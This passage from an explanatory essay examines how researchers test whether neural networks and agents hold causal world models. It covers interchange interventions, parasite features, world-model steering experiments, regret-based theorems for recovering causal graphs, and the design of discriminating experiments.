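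When the algorithm receives two circles followed by a square and a star, B₁ is "same", B₂ is "different" and the answer is no. Replacing B₂ with its value on another input, whose second pair is two crosses, makes B₂ "same" and changes the answer to yes. If part of the network plays the role of B₂, copying that part's activity on the second input into the network's run on the first should change the network's answer too.

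The theory of causal abstraction turns this into a general condition. Let L be the network, i an edit to it, H the algorithm and ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm. Let τ translate the network's activity into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted edit,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Editing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as intervening on the algorithm and running that. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested swaps for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

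These experiments can reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary accuracy. In one test from *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, each image shows three handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the other two the network should use. In every image available to the tester, the ink is red exactly when the digit is large, so a network could read the ink instead of the digit and be just as accurate. When the tester overwrote the networks' internal readings with values from other images, predictions from the intended account of how they work were wrong for 52% of the simpler interventions. The surviving accounts are guaranteed to predict the remaining interventions correctly only if the 64 initial candidates included the true one.

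The activity that plays the role of B₂ is seldom confined to a few neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activity so that a few of the new coordinates stand for each variable. The method found a perfect match for a simple equality relation. It also found one for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal", but that representation consisted of smaller ones that encoded the identities of the words. A perfect match therefore doesn't rule out a more detailed account of what the network does.

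For a world model, the algorithm could be a structural causal model of the pump and the valve. A match would support the claim that the network computes its predictions the way the causal model does, but not that the plant itself works that way.

### Translations that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the condition rules out almost nothing if τ can be arbitrarily complicated. Under their assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce it. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

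The proof relies on the fact that if a layer's activity determines the input, a complicated enough translation can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables from it and select replacement activity that leads to the required answer. The translation is then performing the algorithm's computation, much as an overly powerful probe can perform computation that is credited to the network.

The experiments also tested networks that could not do the task, a case the theorem did not cover. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must name Juana as the recipient. With flexible nonlinear translations, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only when the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly tracked how well the model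 did the task.

The theorem doesn't apply if only linear translations are allowed, but that restriction assumes networks store their variables linearly, which is not always true. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and suggest deciding case by case. They lean towards linear translations in the mango task, but admit they can't give a formal reason.

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, whose very permissive mappings made it trivial for a physical system to run a program. They accept much of the conclusion. A strange translation still gives someone full control over the network in the algorithm's terms, so they are willing to say the network implements the algorithm. But they deny that an implementation always explains something. A good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child solves the pairs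 puzzle with shapes and faces because she judges sameness in general, she should also solve it with arrows.

This reply gives a usable test, which some of the translations in the mango task failed. Their accuracy was low on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists for a fixed set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn one that also works on other inputs.

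*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) answers the objection with several precautions. It allows only linear translations, compares the learned directions with random ones, and counts only the improvement over a crude splice of activity. It then checks whether the directions also work on a different type of case. This last check matters most, because requiring linearity protects less than it seemed to.

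### Joining directions that have nothing to do with each other

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a rotation can make a network appear to use a connection it doesn't have. In its thought experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject seems to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

Suppose one direction in a layer records number, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and later layers use it to choose between "is" and "are". Another direction records gender, with −3 for a man and +3 for a woman, but later layers don't use it. A translation can treat the diagonal between these directions as one feature. Replacing that feature's value in a sentence about a man (gender −3, number −1) with its value from a sentence about a woman (gender +3, number −1) moves the activity only along the diagonal, which adds 3 to both coordinates. Number goes from −1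 to +2, and the network continues "the man next to the counter" with "are".

The network has no path from gender to the verb. The translation read the gender and used it to change number. This is easy to check here, because changing "man" to "woman" in the text doesn't change the verb. In pretrained language models, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such "parasite features" for verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be genuine.

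A world model could produce the same illusion. If one direction records the pump's state and another controls the prediction about the valve, a fitted translation between them can make the model seem to represent the pump as driving the valve.

A feature can also affect the output and still represent something other than what its name suggests. In *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, three language models judged whether arithmetic statements were correct. Distributed alignment search found a small set of directions that looked like a representation of arithmetic truth, since editing them could turn wrong verdicts into right ones. But on new examples, a probe for the true answer in these directions did no better than chance, while a probe for the model's own verdict was right every time. The directions represented the verdict the model was about to give, so editing them could correct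 a wrong verdict simply by reversing it.

Geiger and colleagues set out three requirements for saying that activity in a system represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. The "truth" directions fail the first requirement. Steering alone can't reveal this failure, because it shows only that the activity affects the output. Late in a network, changing almost any activity that carries the answer will change the output.

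### Editing models of games, mazes and robots

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed and edited models that predict the next frame of Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the tokens of the next frame. DIAMOND generates the next frame by gradually removing noise from a random image. The table gives the R² of linear probes for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks.

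| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score aren't very informative, since a probe does just as well on the pixels. The ball is more informative, because a linear probe can't find it in the pixels at all. But in IRIS, a probe on the part that compresses each frame already scores 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts the future adds only 0.02.

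Zhang edited one layer of IRIS on Breakout by moving its activity along a probe's direction. The distance moved correlated almost perfectly (about 0.97) with how much the predictions changed. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations, but the evidence is weak because pushing a network harder in nearly any direction will change its output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The effect was also tiny for the ball, where the largest reported edits produced a divergence of 0.002 between the old and new predictions. At that divergence, the probability of any outcome moved by at most about three percentage points on average. For the paddle, the divergence was 16 times as large.

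The bigger limitation is that the score measures how large a change is, not whether it is correct. If we move the ball feature to the right, the ball should appear further right in the next frame and then bounce off whatever is there. A model that scrambled the bricks instead could get the same score.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, could check for the right change. They trained transformers to read a maze as a list of connections between squares, separated by semicolons, and to write out the path from start to finish. They studied two, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, the first layer gathers information about each connection at the semicolon that follows it. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a single feature for each connection in Terry. In Stan, each connection involved two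 features, one specific to that connection and a general one for semicolons.

The researchers then switched the network's features for maze connections on or off and compared its path with the correct path for the altered maze. Adding a connection worked more often than removing one. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of connections than on their absence.

Adding a connection was a stronger edit than removing one. To add a connection, the researchers set its feature to the highest observed value at every semicolon in the list. To remove one, they set the feature to zero, which changes almost nothing except at the one semicolon where it was active. The names of the two connected squares also stay in the text, where later layers may still be able to access them. Stan's results don't help explain the difference. Every removal failed in Stan, but only because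 the mazes in that test had more connections than Stan could handle. Adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, even when the same maze written as text would have been too long for Stan.

These edits are good evidence that the networks use a map of the maze. The phrase "causal world models" in the title could still mislead, because Spies and colleagues use it to mean representations that preserve the environment's structure and affect what the network does. Nothing happens in these mazes apart from the solver's path, and no passage opens or closes another, so the experiment can't show whether a network has learned what affects what in its environment.

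Physical objects affect one another, which creates a new problem for edits. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the engineer orikabeli edited LeWM, a small JEPA, on a task in which a round arm pushes a T-shaped block. The experiment used ten frames with both objects near the centre, and separate readouts measured how far the arm and the block each moved after an edit.

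Adding a direction to the encoder's activity moved the arm by 60 to 340 pixels and left the rest of the scene coherent. Copying activity from another frame also moved the arm, but only if the block had the same angle in both frames. Edits to single features from a sparse autoencoder failed. No method moved the block cleanly, because every edit that shifted it sideways also shifted the arm by nearly as much. A probe could partly read the block's horizontal position in the first of twelve layers (R² of 0.73), but edits became selective only at about the tenth.

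The proposed explanation is that the block never moves by itself in the training data, so nothing in training required the encoder to separate it from the arm. Joshi and colleagues make the general point with text, where we can't test whether sentiment varies independently of topic unless we see one change without the other. The explanation is plausible but untested, and training on frames that place the arm and the block independently would test it.

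The failure matters because if an edit moves both the block and the arm, we can't attribute the change in the model's next prediction to the block. Even the successful arm edits don't show what pushes what, because orikabeli changed only the encoded positions and left the predictor out of the experiment.

### When the argument becomes circular

Richens and colleagues raise a different objection, that the usual argument from steering "risks circular reasoning". In that argument, a researcher edits a feature, the agent behaves as if the world had changed accordingly, and the researcher concludes that the agent must have a world model. But behaving well after such changes is already a form of competence under interventions, and Richens and Everitt had proved that an agent with enough of this competence must have learned a causal world model. Assuming that the agent responds consistently therefore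 comes close to assuming the conclusion.

The warning applies to consistency that a researcher assumes, and much less to consistency that the researcher measures in a test the network could have failed. The Othello-GPT edits were such a test, because the probe used to make them was trained to read the board, not to produce legal moves. Similarly, the researchers in the maze experiments chose features by how well the features predicted connections, and only then looked at the paths.

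Distributed alignment search is more exposed to circularity, because it adjusts its rotation until swaps produce the answers that the algorithm requires. Good results on those swaps show mainly that the fitting worked, so the real test is whether the results hold for new names or new types of problem. A researcher can also make the argument circular by dismissing failed edits, assuming that they must have missed the world model. Only successes then count, so no result could refute the claim. The rule that disqualifies any action whose outcome the model mispredicts has the same flaw.

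A more common mistake is to generalise from too few edits. A network that responds correctly to a dozen changes in one valve might not respond correctly to changes in other parts of the plant, so these edits alone don't show that it has a causal model of the plant.

Even an edit fitted to the model's responses shows that the chosen activity can change the output on the inputs tested. If the researcher chose the edits independently of the responses and decided beforehand which results would be correct, we can also conclude that the output depends on the feature in the right way over the tested range. Such edits can even show that a world model represents the pump as driving the valve, if they change only the pump and a merely correlational model would have responded differently.

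None of this shows that the pump really drives the valve. Richens and colleagues point out that if we assume only that an agent acts consistently with its own beliefs, their method for extracting a world model returns the model the agent acts on, which may differ from the true dynamics. Steering has the same limitation. If a network consistently represented barometer needles as causing storms, its response to every edit would fit that representation, but it would wrongly predict that moving a needle by hand changes the weather.

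## What an agent's behaviour shows about its causal knowledge

Probing and steering both require access to a network's internal activity. Another approach is to observe only an agent's behaviour and infer what it must know to choose so well. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But Richens and colleagues point out that the 1970 theorem established only that the best regulator follows a deterministic rule, which could be to take the same action in every state. Newer theorems establish much stronger results, including one showing that an entire causal graph can be recovered from an agent's choices.

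### Recovering a causal graph from bets

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a reward that depends on both the decision and the environment. Before it decides, something in the environment changes, and the agent is told what changed. Its regret is the gap between its average reward and the best average it could have achieved.

The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that uses only that variable's own value. For example, a tester can force a valve open or swap open and shut. A tester can also mix interventions, applying one with probability q and another otherwise. Making the valve follow the pump isn't local. If the pump already followed the valve, this change would create a loop, so allowing it would mean assuming in advance which one drives the other.

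Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments, if an agent has zero regret after every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities in it, for every variable that affects the reward directly or indirectly. To recover the graph and probabilities, the tester has to know the list of variables and how the reward is calculated.

In the industrial plant example, X = 1 if the pump is running and Y = 1 if the valve is open. The agent sees neither. It bets on whether the valve is open and wins one point if it is right. The tester announces that the pump has been forced on, and the agent bets on "open". This bet shows only that the valve is open at least half the time when someone forces the pump on.

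To find the exact probability, the tester adds a chance q that the valve is forced shut instead. If p = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the valve is now open with probability

(1 − q) × p

The best bet changes from "open" to "shut" when this equals ½, so a switch at q gives

p = 1 / (2(1 − q))

If the agent switches at q = 4/9, then p = 0.9. If it is already indifferent at q = 0, then p = 0.5. (If it starts by betting on "shut", p is below 0.5, and the tester mixes in do(Y = 1) instead.)

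Three causal accounts of the plant fitted its log equally well. If the pump drives the valve, an agent with zero regret switches at 4/9. If the valve drives the pump, or a hidden controller drives both, the agent is indifferent at 0. Its bets on the valve therefore show whether the first account is right, but they can't distinguish the other two. To distinguish those, the agent would have to bet on the pump as well, because an agent whose payoff depends only on the valve doesn't need to know what the valve affects.

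The same bets can reveal relations between variables that the agent never bets on. Suppose a power supply affects the valve only through the pump, and the tester already knows that the valve is open 90% of the time with the pump forced on and 10% with it forced off. With the supply forced on, the agent's switching point implies that the valve is open 74% of the time. If s is the probability that the pump runs when the supply is on, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.74, so s = 0.8. The full proof repeats this kind of calculation one variable at a time, moving upstream from the reward. Changing one candidate cause while holding everything else fixed shows whether it directly affects a given variable.

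The theorem holds for "almost all" environments because some variables may never affect the best choice. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of the outcome, an agent that maximises its average reward can ignore it.

### Agents that are not quite optimal

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version in which, for small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret. Suppose the betting agent may lose up to 0.05 points on average. It can then switch slightly too early or too late, so a switch at 4/9 shows only that p is between 0.855 and 0.945.

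An agent can miss a weak causal link and still have low regret. If the valve were open 52% of the time with the pump forced on and 48% with it forced off, an agent that treated both as 50% would never lose more than 0.04 points on average. It could therefore keep its regret within 0.05 without knowing that the link exists.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, and recovered the causal models from the agents' choices. They also proved the converse of their theorem, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find choices with low regret.

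The theorem doesn't explain how an agent could get such causal knowledge. Knowing the best bet after an intervention is already interventional information, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem. An agent that has learned only from the plant's passive log can't tell from its data which causal account is correct, and no training method can guarantee low regret without a further assumption. Richens and Everitt describe adapting to new settings as a task that contains a hidden causal discovery problem.

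### When the agent's decision changes the environment

The original theorem excludes any decision that affects the reward by changing the environment, so it covers an agent that labels photographs but not a robot that moves a cup. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction. It also extends the result to settings with several agents and to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state.

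Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), includes a small worked example. The agent's decision affects X, and the tester wants to know whether X affects Y. The agent is rewarded if its decision matches Y. (The paper writes the reward as "D AND Y", but its calculation uses a match. With AND, deciding on 1 would never be worse than deciding on 0, so the agent would have no reason to switch.)

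The tester fixes X at 0, which stops the decision from reaching Y through X and makes the problem the same as the original betting problem. The agent first chooses 0. The tester then gradually raises the chance of do(Y = 1), and the agent switches to 1 when that chance reaches 2/7, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) is 0.7. Repeating the test with X fixed at 1 shows that P(Y = 0 | do(X = 1)) is 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so X affects Y.

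Fixing X also hides how the decision affects X, so the algorithm in the shorter paper doesn't recover the probabilities of variables that the decision directly affects. The tester has to know in advance which variables those are. If a robot's gripper moves a cup that then knocks over a glass, the algorithm can recover how the cup affects the glass but not how reliably the gripper moves the cup. The algorithm also requires the agent's choices to be optimal.

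### Recovering a transition kernel from goals

Richens and colleagues recover the effects of an agent's own actions. Their agent stays in one unchanging environment but pursues many goals. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

Suppose a tester wants to know P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The tester gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. The agent must then complete a fixed number of trials, returning to s and taking action a in each. Under one option, it succeeds if s′ follows in at most k trials. Under the other, it succeeds if s′ follows in more than k.

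If P is 0.5 and there are 24 tries, a good agent chooses "more than 5" over "at most 5", but "at most 18" over "more than 18". As the tester raises the threshold k, the agent switches at about 12, and 12/24 gives the probability, 0.5. The tester doesn't need to watch the tries, because the agent's first action shows which result it treats as more likely.

The accuracy depends on how long a sequence of goals the agent can handle. Let n be the maximum depth, meaning the number of subgoals in a sequence. Each try uses two subgoals, so a depth of 50 allows about 24 tries. Let δ be the failure rate, defined so that the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

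√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | True probability P | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The third row describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. Over such long sequences, even that success rate requires fairly accurate knowledge of the environment. In the last row, the maximum error is twice the probability, so a very competent agent can still treat a one-in-a-hundred event, such as a collision, as impossible.

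Agents that pursue only immediate goals need to know far less. If one action reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the agent only has to know which is better, and it would choose the same action if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal at all immediate goals but no others, its choices give no useful bounds on any transition probability.

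The experiments used a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random actions, and those trained on longer records could handle longer sequences of goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. The recovered kernels were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. This is encouraging for use on imperfect agents, although an environment with 20 visible states is much simpler than one seen through a robot's camera.

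### Why changed environments demand more

An agent can use the same transition kernel to plan for any new goal, because a new goal changes which outcomes the agent wants but not what its actions do. When the environment changes, the kernel changes too, and the agent needs to know which parts of the old kernel still hold. The old kernel may not determine this when variables affect one another within a single time step, as in the pump and valve example.

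If an agent does well at new goals, that is therefore evidence that it meets the own-action standard. Evidence for the any-variable standard comes from doing well after forced changes to other variables. Richens and Everitt show that if an agent has low regret at a single task across all these changes, a causal model of everything that affects the reward can be recovered from its behaviour. Someone with that model could work out the best choice for any other reward that depends on the same variables, so competence in changed environments also implies the causal knowledge needed for those new goals.

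### Average performance, random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, and nobody can check that an agent performs well on every possible goal. Nayebi proves a version of the general-agents theorem that requires only low average regret and allows random choices.

The proof relates regret to how often an agent makes the worse of two bets. Regret here is how far the agent's chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance, as a share of that best chance. If an event has probability 0.9, an agent with a regret of 0.05 can bet against it at most about 6% of the time. If the event has probability 0.52, the same agent can bet against it up to 65% of the time, because the worse bet wins almost as often as the better one. Low regret therefore limits mistakes mainly where one outcome is clearly more likely. A tester can still estimate each transition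 probability by adding up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k" for every k. The average error is small if the average regret is low and the number of tries is large, although a few estimates could be badly wrong.

The recovered kernel gives interventional probabilities only if the agent's choice of an action counts as do(action), which Nayebi states as a separate assumption. Even then, the kernel doesn't generally determine counterfactuals, as Nayebi's two coin-toss worlds illustrated. It does if the environment has no randomness, because it then determines what each action would have done.

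Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state, and relaxes how general the agent must be. Nayebi notes that this extension still assumes the goals are fully observed.

Nayebi's own results for partly hidden environments concern predictions of what the agent will observe. A test specifies a sequence of actions, and the agent bets on whether the observations that follow will be of a certain kind. Suppose a robot saw someone either lock or unlock a door, and a minute later it sees the door closed. The current image is the same in both cases, but the robot should make opposite bets on whether a push will open the door. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it must do badly after at least one of them. Low regret on such bets therefore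 requires memory of whatever affects their outcomes.

But simple yes-or-no bets don't reveal the probabilities. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bet is always the same although the probabilities differ. The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the event to a 65% lottery but prefers a 75% lottery to the event, it is treating the event's probability as about 0.7. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error is at most

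2 × average regret + 1/(4K²)

For an optimal agent and ten lotteries, this is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, the typical error could be as high as 0.15.

Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same probabilities of observations after every sequence of actions, so those probabilities don't generally determine how the hidden state works. An agent can therefore perform perfectly without knowing which mechanism is real.

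### Applying the theorems to a real agent

The theorems are evidence about an agent only to the extent that it meets their conditions. Richens and Everitt's condition is very demanding because the agent has to do well after every mixture of local interventions on every variable. A two-valued variable has four local interventions: leaving it alone, setting it to 0, setting it to 1 and swapping the two values. With 20 such variables there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, before counting mixtures. The proof doesn't use all of them, but it uses far more than a benchmark with a dozen altered environments can test. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this limitation and expect that agents robust to fewer changes still have some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph.

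Average regret is easier to establish than worst-case regret. A tester can estimate it from a few hundred goals drawn at random from a specified collection, whereas no sample can rule out one disastrous failure among a trillion cases. The conclusion applies only to that collection. Nayebi points out that if its goals never test some distinction, no theorem can show that the agent has to make that distinction.

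The theorem also requires the agent to know what has changed. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls this unnatural, because real agents have to find out about changes through their senses, and compares the theorem's agent to one with a sense organ outside the world. One of the original paper's authors agreed in the comments that the set-up is unnatural, but replied that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder. An agent that can do well without being told about the change could be told anyway and ignore the information, so the theorem still applies.

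The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the condition any easier to meet. If nobody tells the betting agent what has changed, it has to bet the same way whether the valve has been forced open or shut, because it sees neither the pump nor the valve. In at least one of these cases it will be wrong half the time or more, so it can't have low regret however much it knows about the plant. An agent that isn't told can meet the condition only if its observations reveal enough about the change.

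Some agents could work out the change as they go. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), an agent tracks the probable state of the world and the probable change to it, and uses both to plan. But the agent starts with a causal model, so its success isn't evidence that adaptation produces one. Success is also weaker evidence of causal knowledge if an agent has time to practise after the change, because it may have learned the new environment by trial and error. Richens and Everitt's argument concerns agents that adapt without retraining. Their example is a doctor who has to make good decisions from the first day on a new ward, where every patient has had a certain treatment.

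A tester can easily tell any language model about an intervention by describing it in words. The LessWrong post suggests using a statement such as "your dietary habits are set to X" and inferring the model's causal beliefs from its choices. Unless those choices also have low regret in the real world, the causal graph recovered from them describes what the model assumes about diet and health, which may be wrong.

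The approximate theorem may need more conditions than the paper lists. A second LessWrong post, *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, identifies three that the proof seems to take for granted. The agent must not choose at random. Its regret must be low for every observation it might make, because an agent with low average regret could still fail completely in a situation that comes up 1% of the time. Its switching points must be slightly shifted versions of the ideal ones.

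In the betting example, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch back and forth many times between q = 0.417 and q = 0.472, because both bets stay within that limit there. This does little harm with only two possible bets, since the agent still has to bet correctly outside that range. With more options, its pattern of choices could be much harder to interpret. Nayebi's theorems allow random choices, but they recover responses to the agent's own actions, not the graph connecting the environment's variables.

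### Encoding a model and using one

Even if an agent meets every condition, recovering a model from its choices doesn't show that it uses one. Richens and colleagues say their theorem establishes that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, but not "its specific use (e.g. for planning)". An agent could choose its bets only by looking them up in a table that lists the best bet for every mixture of interventions on the power supply, pump and valve. It would have zero regret, and the tester could recover the correct causal graph from its choices.

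The first LessWrong post objects that the term "world model" implies a separate part of the agent that represents the world and that the rest of the agent consults, whereas the theorem concerns only behaviour. It compares the result to a classic theorem in decision theory, which states that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if maximising some numerical measure of value. The person need not calculate such numbers.

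The post also points out that the tester chooses the variables. Depending on that choice, the method might recover how a person thinks sodium intake affects blood pressure and arterial stiffness, or how they think dietary habits affect life expectancy. Both graphs could be accurate, but they can't both be the form in which the person stores the knowledge.

How much this objection matters depends on what "causal world model" means. It is decisive on the structural view, which requires matching parts inside the agent. The functional view requires only correct answers to interventional questions, and the recovery method does extract these from the agent. There is also less reason than with a probe to suspect that the knowledge comes from the tester's tools, because Richens and colleagues' algorithm is the same for every agent and environment that meets their conditions, and it gets information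 about the transition probabilities only from the agent's choices.

An agent whose choices encode the right answers may be unable to use them for anything else. The betting table contains enough information to work out how often the pump runs when the power supply is on, but it can't answer that question or plan a repair. Richens and Everitt suggest that agents trained across many environments could reuse their causal knowledge on tasks they never trained for. The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain the necessary information, but we would have to test a particular agent on such tasks to find out whether it can reuse that information.

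Poor behaviour is also weak evidence that an agent lacks a causal model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might have an accurate model and still fail because it plans badly. A probe could then find knowledge that the agent's choices don't reveal. An agent may also have no way to find out that a valve has jammed. If it then acts as though the valve still worked, its failure doesn't show what it would have predicted had it known.

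## Designing a test that would settle the question

Probes, steering and an agent's choices help show what a model represents, but only an experiment can show whether its answers about interventions are right. A causal model and a correlational one must predict different results for that experiment, and they often predict the same result for the most obvious experiment.

### Finding an intervention that separates the rivals

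Suppose a company claims that its network has learned that the pump drives the valve in the industrial plant. The tester first specifies the variables, how to measure them and which interventions the claim covers. Here the interventions are forcing the pump on or off, forcing the valve open or shut, and doing both together. The tester also records which physical actions count as each intervention, so that nobody can disqualify an unwelcome result afterwards. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar declaration that also states the model's purpose and how far ahead it predicts.

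The next step is to write down rival models that fit the training data equally well. If the data come only from passive observation, the causal hierarchy theorem guarantees at least one such rival. An obvious rival encodes only correlations, so it makes the same prediction whether a value is forced or observed. In another, a hidden controller drives both the pump and the valve.

| Question | Pump drives valve | Correlations only | Hidden controller |
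|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open, after seeing the pump on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Valve open, after forcing the pump on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Pump running, after forcing the valve open | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The tester can expose a network that has learned only correlations by forcing the valve open, because the network will wrongly predict that the pump is running. Most people would force the pump on and check the valve instead, but the network would predict that result correctly. Forcing the pump on is still necessary to rule out the hidden controller.

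### How many trials it takes

When the tester forces the valve open, one prediction is that the pump will be running with probability 0.9, and the other is 0.5. Each time the pump is running, the odds in favour of 0.9 rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each time it is stopped, they fall by a factor of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If 0.9 is true, the logarithm of the odds therefore grows on average by

0.9 × ln 1.8 − 0.1 × ln 5 = 0.368 per trial

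Starting from even odds, reaching 100 to 1 takes about 13 trials (ln 100 / 0.368). If 0.5 is true, the average gain per trial is 0.511 in the other direction, so about 9 trials are enough. A minute of passive observation multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so no amount of it would change them.

These are averages, so a particular run may need more trials. If 0.9 is true, 13 trials reach 100 to 1 only 62% of the time. With 31 trials, the chance of reaching 100 to 1 in favour of the correct prediction is at least 96%, whichever prediction is correct. Predictions that are close together take far more trials to separate. Separating 0.55 from 0.5 takes about 920 trials if 0.55 is true, so it is worth looking for the intervention on which the rival predictions differ most.

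The tester should record the network's predictions before intervening and choose the times of the interventions at random, so that they aren't correlated with anything else in the plant. The network's prediction may match neither of the rival predictions. If the true probability is 0.9, for example, rejecting a prediction of 0.7 at the same odds takes about 40 trials.

If the real intervention is too dangerous, a simulator can replace the plant, but *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) warns that a benchmark's conclusions are only as reliable as the simulator behind them. If the simulator's programmer assumed that the pump drives the valve, the test will support the company's claim whether or not it is true. Testers can first check the simulator against a few safe interventions on the real plant.

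### Testing combinations the network has never seen

A plant with ten two-valued variables has 20 single interventions, since the tester can set each variable to 0 or 1. It has 45 pairs of variables with four settings each, which makes 180 interventions on pairs. The tester can set each variable to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations in all, including the one with no intervention. At 13 trials each and one trial a minute, the single interventions would take a little over four hours, the pairs 39 hours and the full set nearly 18 months.

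If the training data include all 20 single interventions, a network can answer questions about them from a table with 20 rows. That table has no rows for pairs of interventions, so a network relying on it would have to guess. Its chance of guessing the right yes-or-no answer for all of 20 unseen pairs is about one in a million. Success on those pairs is therefore strong evidence against a simple lookup table.

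It is weaker evidence against a table with a crude rule for combining rows, such as adding their effects. Suppose an alarm sounds only when two independent sensors are both on, and each is on half the time. The alarm normally sounds 25% of the time, and forcing either sensor on raises this to 50%. Adding the two increases predicts 75% for forcing both on, but the true answer is 100%. If the alarm sounded in every trial, about 16 trials would favour 100% over 75% by 100 to 1. The tester should choose pairs where addition fails, as it does here. If the training data already contain pairs, the tester should use triples for the same reason, and there are 960 of them.

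### Taxi routes with forced detours

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied a test of this kind to transformers that give taxi directions. The transformers learned from sequences of turns between points in Manhattan and never saw a map. Nearly every turn they proposed was legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

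The network might have learned the street map, or only the usual turns on the usual routes. These two possibilities would lead to different results when a taxi goes off course, so the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid, by the chance of a detour at each turn.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
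|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes, with street lengths varied | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so two of the networks had no examples of recovering from one, which is another case of poor coverage. The random-walk network was trained on many more kinds of route, but also on about 30 times as many sequences as the shortest-route network, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

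Even the random-walk network seemed to lack a coherent map. When Vafa, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 of its routes, the map had streets with impossible directions and roads that would have to pass over others. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much more accurate.

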